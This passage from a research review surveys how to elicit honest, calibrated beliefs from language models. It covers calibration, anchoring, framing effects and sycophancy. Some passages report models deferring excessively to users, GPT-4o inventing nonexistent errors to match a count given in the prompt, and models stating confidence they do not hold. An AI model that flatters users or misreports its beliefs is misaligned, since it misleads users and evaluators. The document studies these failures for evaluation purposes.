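Suppose a model estimates 30% and gives a range of 25% to 35%. The width is 10 percentage points, so if q is 2, the corrected range extends 20 points on each side of the estimate, from 10% to 50%. In the experiment, q was typically between 2 and 5, and the corrected ranges contained close to 95% of the true values in most cases. Hobor and colleagues describe this as making the ranges two to five times as wide, but their formula extends the range by q widths on each side of the estimate, which makes it four to ten times as wide.

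Some of the overconfidence may come from a misunderstanding. At least some of the questions asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually describes the error from surveying only a sample of people, not the respondent's own ignorance. Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, found signs of this confusion in GPT-4o. For each of 2,096 real pairs of variables, they asked it to predict the correlation, a number from −1 to 1, and to give a standard deviation, a measure of how far the truth might lie from its estimate. It gave a standard deviation of 0.1 in 74% of cases.

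GPT-4o gave the same answer for 46 of 50 pairs of variables whose names were random strings, so it could know nothing about them. In all 50 cases it said it had assumed a sample of 100. In a sample of that size, the measured correlation between two unrelated variables varies by about 0.1 by chance. A model's explanation of its own answer isn't strong evidence, but this one is consistent with the 0.1 it gave.

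Clearer instructions haven't solved the problem. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas told models to express their uncertainty about a population's average, not the variation between individuals. They wrote 178 questions about quantities such as the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury is in a certain range. They combined the conditions at random, so the answers were unlikely to be in the training text. Even for the best models, only about 80% of the true values fell within two to three standard deviations of the mean, whereas 95% should fall within two for a well-calibrated normal distribution. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on five observations from the population, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

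Renda and colleagues also compared asking for quantiles, for a mean and standard deviation, and for a mathematical curve directly. The choice made no important difference for either of the two models they tested. This suggests that SHELF's questions may not cure overconfidence in models. However, the quantile prompt requested all five numbers in one reply, while a SHELF facilitator challenges the lowest and highest values before asking for anything else.

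### Building a distribution from tokens

Gong and Castro Fernandez derived a distribution from GPT-4o's token probabilities instead of asking it about its uncertainty. They had it write a single correlation, such as −0.69, and looked up the most likely alternatives for each token, such as a different sign or different digits. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer to get that answer's probability, then added together the probabilities of different spellings of the same number, such as "0.65" and ".65". Finally, they replaced each number with a small bell curve to produce a smooth distribution.

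The 95% ranges from this method contained 89.2% of the true correlations, compared with 49.1% for the ranges based on the stated means and standard deviations. But most of the gain came from tuning the width of the bell curves on 300 pairs with known correlations, which gave a standard deviation of 0.4. With a standard rule for the width, the ranges contained only 59.9%. Curves as wide as the tuned ones would produce a 95% range of about −0.75 to 0.75 even if the model put all of its probability on zero.

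An uninformative distribution that treated every correlation from −1 to 1 as equally likely also captured the true value 92.3% of the time, but its average error was 0.51, about twice the token method's 0.26. The tokens therefore provided useful estimates, but most of the calibration came from the tuning.

### Can a model replace the expert?

Statisticians often want these distributions as priors. A prior represents what someone thinks about a quantity before seeing the data, and a good one helps most when data are scarce. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to get priors from models instead of human experts. They asked models to play an expert, a group of experts or a non-expert, and sometimes told them to use SHELF. They compared the answers with priors that other researchers had collected from six psychologists.

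The results were poor. Most models put the typical effect in a psychology experiment at 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, while GPT-4 put it at 0.5. Having them play different kinds of psychologist made no noticeable difference. Their priors for correlations had little in common with real psychologists' priors. When the team asked about December weather in 25 cities, many of the priors did no better than a simple model fitted to two observations. The experiment is a weak test of SHELF, though, because mentioning the protocol in a prompt doesn't supply a facilitator or a second expert to argue with.

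In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) had more success with a narrower task. They used linear models, which predict an outcome by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. They asked language models for a prior on each weight, phrased the request in 100 ways and combined the answers. One application was detecting urinary infections in people with dementia, using private data that the language models could not have seen. Predictions made with these priors reached the same accuracy as those made with an uninformative prior, but more than six months earlier in the data collection.

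Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested the same practice against stronger alternatives, the best standard methods that use no language model. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for priors. The clearest benefit was on New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have memorized. With 20 sales as training data, the model's priors reduced the prediction error by 5.8%. The priors helped slightly on two of the other three main data sets and increased the average error on the last. On 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. The models' stated 95% ranges contained between 10% and 100% of the true weights.

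The audit also showed that an average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer, because the errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) across repeated samples, paraphrases and the two companies' models. Much of the shared error arose because the models gave the effect of each measurement on its own, when the task needed its effect with the others held fixed. For instance, the number of bathrooms predicts a house's price well, but much less well among houses of the same size.

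Suppose every answer is wrong by the same 0.5 and also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone who treats 20 answers as independent will divide 0.3 by the square root of 20 and report an uncertainty of about 0.07, even though the average is still wrong by 0.5. Zou and Liu ran most of these tests only on the Gemini model, so the correlations may differ for stronger models.

### Feeding the answers back as data

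Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used a method from psychology that recovers a prior without asking for it. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they proceeded in three steps:

1. Give the model a man's current age and ask how long he will live.
2. Choose a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer.
3. Ask the same question about a man of the new age.

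The experiment used 100 separate chains of 12 rounds each. Early answers in a chain depend on the starting age, but later ones should depend only on the model's general assumptions about lifespans.

The reason comes from probability theory. Let h be the lifespan and d the current age. A respondent who reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, has a prior p(h) and answers with a random draw from

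p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Suppose the lifespans in one round follow the prior. Drawing an age for each lifespan from p(d | h) gives pairs that follow the joint distribution of lifespans and ages. Drawing a new lifespan for each age from p(h | d) preserves that joint distribution, so the new lifespans also follow the prior. Under mild conditions, chains that start from other distributions converge to the prior.

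GPT-4's priors peaked in about the same places as people's for lifespans, film earnings, cake baking times and other everyday quantities. Its prior was more accurate than people's for the reigns of the pharaohs, which people overestimate. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether a recovered prior could predict the model's other answers. When the model judged how strongly a protein affected a gene, its recovered prior predicted the judgements slightly better than a flat prior did on three of four measures. They then tried the method on events that models often refuse to forecast. GPT-4's median date was 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

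The theory requires the model's answers to be random draws from p(h | d). In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Cui and Yu (2025) showed that answers produced another way can still yield what looks like a prior. Zhu and Griffiths had also asked GPT-4 to predict 100 flips of a coin after seeing the results of ten, and the chains ended up with coins that nearly always landed on the same side. People's answers show a similar pattern, but a model that copies the observed rate would produce it too. After seeing seven heads in ten flips, such a model predicts 70 in 100. The next simulated ten flips might have eight heads, and the count keeps changing until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. The average count across chains stays the same, so 70% of chains that start at seven heads end with all heads.

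The result would then reflect the starting point and not any belief about coins. Cui and Yu therefore suggest varying the starting point and checking whether the final distribution changes. GPT-4o mini's final distribution changed almost exactly as the copying explanation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled around 50% heads from every starting point. Every model they tried settled on a similar distribution of lifespans regardless of the starting point, which supports using the method for lifespans. They did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result remains in doubt.

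The method is attractive for honesty tests because no single question reveals what the evaluator is looking for, which makes a rehearsed answer less likely. However, it can't detect a consistent bias in the replies. For example, a model that exaggerated every lifespan by a few years would shift the final distribution.

### An accurate distribution need not be a belief

Correcting a model's ranges can make them more accurate without bringing them closer to what the model believes. In the earlier example, the model estimated 30% with a range of 25% to 35%, and conformal prediction widened the range to 10% to 50%. The wider range is a better guide to the truth, but it includes the evaluator's information about the model's past errors. If the model later told a user that the figure was 45%, it would seem honest when judged by the wider range, although its own answer had given that figure almost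 no chance. Conversely, a model that sincerely reports a much too narrow range is overconfident but not lying.

Capstick and colleagues found that a distribution can be useful without matching the model's own predictions. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo invented cases, asked it to predict the outcomes with a linear rule, and calculated which weights would produce its predictions. The distribution of these weights differed from the model's stated priors on all five data sets, by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). The calculated weights were often close to zero, so the model made little use of the relationships it had described.

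They suggest that either the stated priors misrepresent what the model knows, or the model knows it but cannot use it when predicting. They favour the second explanation because the stated priors improved the statistical models. The experiment used an old language model and depended on its ability to imitate a linear rule, so the gap between stated priors and predictions may be smaller in current systems. Still, even if accurate, stated priors like these would fail the requirement that the same number predict what the model does. An honesty test should therefore use the model's raw answers, keep any corrected ranges separate, and include a task in which the model has to rely on the belief it reported.

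## How do anchors and question wording move a model's estimates?

A model's raw answer can serve as a report of its belief only if it depends on the claim in question and not on incidental features of the prompt, such as an anchor. SHELF and IDEA order their questions to guard against anchoring in people. An evaluator who borrows that order needs to know how strongly anchors affect models and whether it helps with them too.

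### The anchoring index

Psychologists measure anchoring by showing some respondents a low number and others a high one. They then divide the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between the two numbers:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT models what the temperature in Ottawa would be at 1 pm on a Sunday, after showing them a prediction, or anchor, of either 60°F or 76°F. The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. If the median estimate were 64°F after the low anchor and 72°F after the high one, the index would be (72 − 64) / (76 − 60) = 0.5. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates move as far as the anchors do. For people,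 the index is usually about 0.4 to 0.6.

The index measures movement, which isn't always a mistake. A sensible respondent might move towards a weather prediction, because it carries some information, but should ignore a number from a slot machine.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of anchor on 11 models with SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty of the questions had two steps. For example, the researchers asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then asked for the number with the first exchange still in the context. The other 40 questions each came after an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers sampled 100 answers from each model in each condition.

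They counted a two-step question as anchored if the high and low anchors produced significantly different answers and the index was above 0.4. The irrelevant numbers had no high and low versions, so for those questions they compared the answers with answers to the plain question and required an average change of more than 20%. By these standards, anchors affected between 22% and 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The lowest figure was for Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before answering, and the highest was for a tiny Qwen model. For GPT-4o, the figure was 27% overall, with 37% for two-step questions and 13% for questions with irrelevant numbers.

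The lower figure is the better estimate of GPT-4o's irrational anchoring, because someone who hears the question about 2,500 fjords may reasonably infer that the true number is near that figure. Neither measure records the direction of the shift, so a model whose estimates moved away from the anchor would still count as anchored.

The team tried several remedies on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and none removed the effect. The most successful remedy had the model set out a standard for its answer before giving one. It cut Llama's share of anchored questions from 35% to 25%. For Qwen, it helped with the two-step questions but worsened the effect of irrelevant numbers. Giving Llama useful background knowledge raised its share of anchored questions to 51%, which is a reason to follow IDEA's practice of withholding background data at first.

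### Asking a model to ignore the number

Lou and Sun used 62 questions from a prediction game, with 30 runs per condition. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions. Anchoring was much stronger on the 12 questions where the anchor was another forecaster's prediction. On a typical one of these questions, GPT-4o's average answer moved 95% as far as the prediction did.

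When the model was then told that the prompt contained an expert's answer and that it should ignore it, the typical movement was 97%. Asking the model to reason step by step, to state general principles first or to reflect on its answer didn't help much either. Part of this movement may be deference to the forecaster, but either way, an evaluator can't fix a question that contains an anchor by adding a warning.

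Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better, but only when they lay on either side of the answer it gave without them. This was the case for eight of the 12 questions, and seeing both predictions brought GPT-4 back close to that answer. On the other four, both predictions were on the same side, and GPT-4 settled somewhere between the answers it gave when shown each one separately. For one of these questions, it answered 6 without an anchor, about 9 and 12 with each prediction separately, and 10 with both.

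SHELF relies on a similar cancellation when it elicits a lower and an upper bound before the median. Bounds that the model chooses will normally lie on opposite sides of its estimate, so the method has some chance of working. If an evaluator supplies the bounds instead, both may fall on the same side, and the evaluator can't check this without already knowing what the model would have estimated without them.

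### Confidence, post-training and the inside of the model

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were right. Susceptibility also depended on post-training. If this pattern is general, researchers could use irrelevant numbers to check a model's stated confidence. If a model reports 95% confidence in a figure but changes the figure after reading about a slot machine, its confidence is probably lower than reported.

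Owusu and colleagues looked for where the anchor acts inside Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, both with and without post-training. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct value and both anchors. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine introduced the anchor, and in the comparison prompt a string of Xs replaced the number. The researchers measured the correct answer's lead over the anchor:

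m = raw score of the correct option − raw score of the anchor option

The lead shrank in all four models. A high anchor moved the post-trained Qwen model's average estimate by 20% of the range of options, compared with 13% for the version without post-training. In Llama, the shift was only 2% with post-training and 4% without.

To find which parts of the model produced the anchor's effect, the team ran the prompt without the anchor but replaced most of the model's internal activity with activity from the anchored run. If keeping a small set of connections at their values from the run without the anchor restored the correct answer's lead, those connections carried the effect. Connections between components explained the effect much better than whole components did, and largely the same connections carried the effects of low and high anchors. They were mostly in the middle and later layers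 of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama, where Huang and colleagues had also found the effect. Post-training did not change the general location of these connections but changed which ones mattered most.

These experiments don't show whether the anchor changes the model's internal estimate of the quantity or only which option the model chooses. The distinction matters for an honesty test, because the anchored answer misreports the model's belief if the estimate is unchanged, but reports it if the anchor has altered the estimate. Running a probe for the correct value with and without the anchor could help distinguish these cases.

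### Does longer reasoning help?

The two reasoning models in the SynAnchors study had the lowest rates of anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were also less susceptible to anchoring in simulated price negotiations. But reasoning models often differ from other models in size and training, so these comparisons can't show that the reasoning itself reduces anchoring.

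Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this more directly by switching reasoning on and off in GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The experiment covered seven models, six biases and 30 business scenarios from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In the anchoring test, a model estimates a percentage either directly or after judging whether the percentage is above or below a given number.

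Of the six biases, only anchoring ran in the same direction as it does in humans. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce any model's overall bias, but the extra reasoning was often short. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whatever limit Kraishan set, and Claude averaged no more than 620. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that a little reflection eliminates anchoring, but weaker evidence about the effect of several thousand tokens.

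Kraishan got more promising results with a simple instruction telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring decreased on all five questions that tested for it, but with so few questions, the improvement could still be due to chance (p = 0.057).

The effect of an anchor also varies widely between models on the same task. In a pricing scenario in *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13% and GPT-4.5 had 6%, while the other models gave the same price in every run regardless of the anchor. One scenario can't show that those models resist anchors in general, but it suggests that evaluators should measure the effect on the model and question they are using.

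### Five biases in newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. Jhang registered the plan in October 2026, before collecting the main data, and tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, the small Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort. Jhang asked each question in two formats, one for a single estimate and one for five estimates with weights that add up to 1, and then averaged the weighted estimates.

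A question about a man called Tomasz shows how the second format works. The prompt described him as a keen hiker who records the birds he sees, and asked how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol's single answer was 2%. Its five estimates were 0.5% (weight 0.15), 1% (0.30), 2% (0.30), 3% (0.15) and 5% (0.10), which give a weighted average of 1.925%.

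| Experiment | What the model saw | What a human-like bias would look like | Result with single estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | A figure 1.5 times too high or too low, presented as random or as coming from a reliable source | Estimates follow the random figure | No confirmed effect in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b |
| Hindsight | The outcome of an event, then a request to predict it from the original situation alone | The actual outcome seems to have been more predictable than it was | A small shift in the opposite direction in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini settings |
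| Base rates | How common a condition is, and how accurate a test for it is | The estimate neglects how common the condition is | Very little error |
| Conjunctions | A description of a person, then statements about that person | "A and B" seems more likely than B alone | "A and B" scored 2 to 3 points higher relative to B when the questions were in separate contexts, in the same four |
| Defaults | Two options, one of them labelled at random as the current or preselected choice | The labelled option seems better | No confirmed effect |

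Some of these tasks are now easy for models. If 1% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, then 0.9% of those tested are true positives and 9.9% are false positives. The probability of having the condition after a positive test is 0.9 / 10.8, or about 8.3%. People often give a much higher figure. Jhang dropped the formal base-rate tests because the models' answers were so close to correct that the five-estimate format had little bias to remove.

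The anchoring result is less reassuring than it looks because the questions provide little evidence about cases where the respondent is uncertain, which is when evaluators mostly use elicitation protocols. A model that can recall a mountain's height has good reason to ignore any number it is shown first. Jhang also dropped the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because, in trial runs, they could already answer too many of the questions correctly.

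Jhang measured anchoring with logarithms, so that anchors too high and too low by the same factor would count equally:

index = (ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)) / (ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor))

If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and about 67. Estimates of 110 and 100 would then give an index of ln(1.1) / ln(2.25), or about 0.12. Jhang decided in advance that an index below 0.10 would be too small to matter in practice. For effects on probabilities, the threshold was 5 percentage points.

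Jhang planned 45 tests across five experiments, some for bias in single estimates and others for the difference between asking for one estimate and asking for five weighted ones. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in a particular direction after allowing for missing answers, and only one found an effect clearly larger than its threshold. In that test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b what had happened and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one increased the model's error by about 11 points, but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about 4 points.

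The five-estimate format affected anchoring just as inconsistently. It lowered Qwen3-8B's index for random anchors from about 0.95 to 0.34, but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from about 0.04 to 0.20. These figures are not from the 45 formal tests, but they suggest that the format can reduce anchoring in a model that copies almost any number it is given and increase it in one that had nearly ignored the anchor.

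### The cost of asking for weights

The five-estimate format makes two changes: the model produces weights, and the evaluator uses them to calculate an average. In a later preregistered experiment, Jhang separated the effects of these two changes using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6, all without extended reasoning. The questions were problems like the medical test above, where the right answer follows from the numbers given.

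| What the prompt asked for | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 |
| A short calculation, then one estimate | 0.8 |
| Several estimates without weights | 7.8 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 |

Asking models for weights added 2.75 points of error. When Jhang replaced the weights in those answers with equal weights, the error changed by only about 0.05 points. Almost all of the added error therefore came from the models giving worse estimates when asked for weights, though the experiment doesn't show why they did.

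Jhang's result matters for SHELF because respondents using its chips or quantiles also divide probability among possible values. In Jhang's experiment, the format changed the stated opinion, whereas SHELF assumes that the format only helps respondents express an opinion they already have. An evaluator who gets 30% from a plain question and an average of 40% from a histogram can't assume that the histogram describes the same belief more fully.

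The result doesn't show that SHELF would fail with models. Each problem had one correct answer, so a model that did the arithmetic had no uncertainty to spread over five values, whereas SHELF is for quantities that nobody can calculate. Asking for five estimates in one reply also leaves out the facilitator's challenges. Renda and colleagues found that the format made little difference on questions with more uncertainty.

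Jhang also varied the order of the estimates in the reply. Neither giving a best estimate before the other candidates nor listing the candidates from lowest to highest made a reliable difference on average across the four models. The candidates weren't plausible bounds, so this is only indirect evidence about asking for the extremes first. Still, it gives no reason to expect the order that helps people to help models too.

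### Positive and negative wording, option order and response scales

Researchers can test for framing effects by stating the same facts positively or negatively. Suppose that 60% of a population belongs to group A, where 50% succeed at a task, and 40% belongs to group B, where 40% succeed. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. A negative version says that 50% of group A and 60% of group B fail, but still asks for the success rate.

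In an exploratory test with problems of this kind, Jhang found gaps between the two versions of about 13 points for GPT-4o mini and 22 points for Nemotron 3.5 when the models answered on scales other than 0 to 100. For gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering, the gap was practically zero. In the later experiment with four models, the average gap was about 9 points for single estimates and disappeared when the models did a short calculation first. The wording seems to have led to arithmetic mistakes, such as forgetting to convert a failure rate into a success rate, more than to a preference for positive descriptions.

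It is less obvious how to correct for wording effects when a question involves no calculation. In Kraishan's business decisions, framing shifted all seven models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. An evaluator who looked only for the human pattern could miss this shift and conclude that wording had no effect.

Wording can also affect a model's stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, 2026) reports that presenting a model's own answer as the user's, then asking how confident the model is in it, reduced overconfidence and improved calibration by up to 26%. Because the answer is the same in both versions, asking both ways would show how much the stated confidence depends on whom the answer is attributed to.

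In multiple-choice questions, the position of an option can also affect the model's answer. Older models such as GPT-2 strongly tended to choose option A, a tendency that *Anchored Answers* (2025) traces to components inside the model. To correct for position effects, Owusu and colleagues put the options in 20 random orders and averaged the results for each value. This is practical with a model but would exhaust a human expert. Averaging evens out the effect of position, and the variation between orders shows how large that effect was.

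Changing the response scale is riskier. Jhang tried scales of 0 to 13 and 0 to 15 in place of 0 to 100, partly to see whether unfamiliar scales would stop models from repeating numbers in the question. When the problem gave percentages, the share of answers that repeated one of them fell from 31% to about 1%, but the average error rose by about 7 points. In an earlier exploratory round, Qwen3-8B's error had fallen from 33 to 21 points on the 0 to 13 scale, but the larger test found no such improvement on average across four models.

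Requiring probabilities to add up to 100% can also distort them. For questions with three possible answers, Jhang got slightly lower errors by letting the model give any three percentages and rescaling them afterwards (7.4 points instead of 8.7). An evaluator who does this should keep the original numbers, because a set that adds up to 130% is a sign that the model has no coherent view.

Survey researchers also watch for habits of accepting an option that is already ticked or agreeing with whatever a statement claims. Jhang's experiment on defaults tested the first and confirmed no effect. A simple check for the second is to present a claim and its negation in separate contexts. If the model gives each 70%, its answers add up to 140% instead of 100%, and a habit of agreeing is one likely reason.

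In the stronger 2026 models, the effects have shrunk most where the right answer follows from a calculation or a fact the model knows, as with base rates, matched positive and negative wording, and anchors on familiar quantities. They have shrunk less for judgements without a checkable answer, as Kraishan's business scenarios show. Evaluators also most need a belief report for these judgements, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

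### Asking again in a fresh context

People can't forget an anchor when asked to, and models are bad at answering as if they hadn't seen one. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with or without the applicant's race and gender. They measured how far this information moved the log-odds of saying yes, then asked the models in several ways to disregard it.

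| Instruction to GPT-4.1 | Average distance from its answer without the information, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 9.24 |
| Answer a version without them, later in the same conversation | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved GPT-4.1's answers further from those it gave when it actually lacked the information. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, which has some value for fairness, but they didn't help recover the original answer, which is what an evaluator wants. Lou and Sun's failed instruction to ignore a prediction fits this pattern, although Christian and Mazor didn't test numerical anchors.

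The reliable remedy is to ask again in a fresh context without the information, which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. The evaluator should write the clean question rather than leave it to the model. When Christian and Mazor let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves, Qwen often left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender, and both models frequently didn't consult the copy at all.

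A fresh context also removes the model's own earlier answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models become more confident as they build on what they have already said. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell from about 87% to 78% over five turns on open-ended questions, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The drift was modest and the experiment small, but the result is relevant to any protocol that asks for bounds, a median and quartiles in one conversation.

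Asking each question in a separate conversation doesn't always work, because some protocol steps make sense only in sequence. A facilitator can't ask an expert to reconsider a range that the expert has never given. Separate contexts also made related answers slightly less consistent with each other in Jhang's conjunction experiment. A practical compromise is to run the full sequence in one conversation and ask for the median alone in many fresh ones. If the medians differ by more than the variation between runs, the earlier steps have moved the estimate.

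Clearing the context doesn't help if the anchor is part of the question. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 short passages. Some prompts said the passage had exactly two more errors than it did, and others said it had two fewer. This four-error difference changed the number of errors reported by 3.3 to 3.7 in the GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by about 0.2 in the two Gemini models. In one passage, GPT-4o reached the number in the prompt by inventing errors, including nonexistent spaces before punctuation.

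Yang's experiment can't separate anchoring from obedience. A model that reads "exactly six errors" may change its estimate, or it may still believe there are four and list six because it takes the phrase as an instruction. Asking a fresh copy of the model whether each listed error is real would help tell these cases apart.

When the question contains no number, a model's estimates reveal habits from its training. When Yang asked only whether the text had errors, GPT-5.4 reported about seven more per passage than the human annotator had marked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported nearly three fewer. Some of GPT-5.4's extra errors may be real errors that the annotator missed or chose to allow. But the two models differed by ten errors on average on the same passages, and asking either of them again in a fresh context would produce much the same tendency.

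## How do other people's opinions move a model's answers?

The effect of an opinion is harder to interpret than the effect of a random number, because the opinion may be good evidence. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.70 to the claim that a bridge opened before 1900, and a user replies that it opened later. If the model drops to 0.60, it may have sensibly allowed for the user's knowledge of the area. If it drops to 0.20, it may have trusted the user far too much. The answer misreports the model's belief only if the model still puts the claim at 0.70 and wrote a lower number because the user seemed to want one.

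Sycophancy is a model's excessive deference to what the user appears to believe or want. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often a model changes its answer after the user objects, which doesn't separate good revisions from bad or insincere ones. The counts vary widely. In an early experiment described in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 4% to 11% for the same question, and 15% to 34% when the user asserts something false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites 2025 work in which remarks such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time. The tasks differ, so these figures don't show a trend.

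### How far an opinion should move a belief

Bayes' rule provides a yardstick. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If a source is right a share r of the time and contradicts the claim, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − r) / r

This is because the source is right a fraction r of the time, so it contradicts false claims at rate r and true claims at rate 1 − r.

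A model with a credence of 0.70 in a claim has odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. If a source that is right 60% of the time says the claim is false, the model should multiply its odds by 0.4 / 0.6, which gives odds of 1.56, or a credence of about 0.61. If the model moves to 0.35 instead, its new odds are 0.54, so it has multiplied the old odds by 0.23. Solving (1 − r) / r = 0.23, where r is how often the source would have to be right to justify that change, gives r = 0.81. The model has treated the source as if it were right about 81% of the time instead of 60%.

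The formula assumes that the source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, and that its mistakes are independent of the model's. The opinion of a user who read the same encyclopedia article as the model adds very little evidence, and repeating it adds none. If a user made the same objection five times and the model counted each one as new evidence, its probability for the claim would fall from 0.70 to about 0.24, when it should fall only to 0.61.

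The main practical difficulty is that users rarely come with a known value of r.

### The same opinion from a stranger and from the user

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) address this in *BASIL* by varying who holds the opinion. They asked models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was morally acceptable. Each question had three versions: one with no opinion, one in which a named third party believed the outcome would occur, and one in which the user believed it ("I believe ..."). The third party's opinion carries roughly the same information as the user's, so any further shift in the model's answer when the user holds the opinion looks like deference to the user.

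They measured movement in log-odds:

user effect = ln(p / (1 − p)) with the user's opinion − ln(p / (1 − p)) with the third party's opinion

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

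A shift of 0.08 moves an answer from 50% to 52%, and a shift of 1.16 moves it from 50% to 76%. The user effect was statistically significant in all six models, but in GPT-4o mini about four-fifths of the total movement occurred regardless of who held the opinion. If a test had compared only "no opinion" with "user's opinion", all of that movement would have looked like sycophancy.

The comparison is imperfect. A user may know more about their own negotiation than a stranger does, which would justify giving the user's opinion some extra weight. Atwell and colleagues also point out that a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to be hinting at their own, which could cause an error in the other direction.

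BASIL's second measure asks whether the opinion makes the model's probabilities less consistent with each other. The model also states how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were going to occur and if it weren't. Suppose it answers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

If the model states 0.75 without the user's opinion and 0.85 with it, its error rises from 0.08 to 0.18. In the experiments, the typical error was between 0.20 and 0.45 before anyone gave an opinion, and adding the user's opinion changed it by −0.03 to +0.06. The error rose when the model's answer had been too high and moved higher, and usually fell when the answer had been too low.

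This measure is less informative than the first. The 0.67 doesn't take the opinion into account, so a model that started at exactly 0.67 and made a small, justified move would show more error. If a model's estimate is already too high and moves higher, its error necessarily rises. Atwell and colleagues also define a model's belief as the probability it states, so neither measure can detect when a model states a probability it doesn't believe.

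### Users, experts and lookup tools

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models treat a user's claim much like any other information in the context, and that sycophancy occurs when they give it too much weight. The researchers tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions each model answered correctly, then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had found most plausible. The sentence either gave the user's own view ("I believe the answer is C") or attributed the same answer to an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

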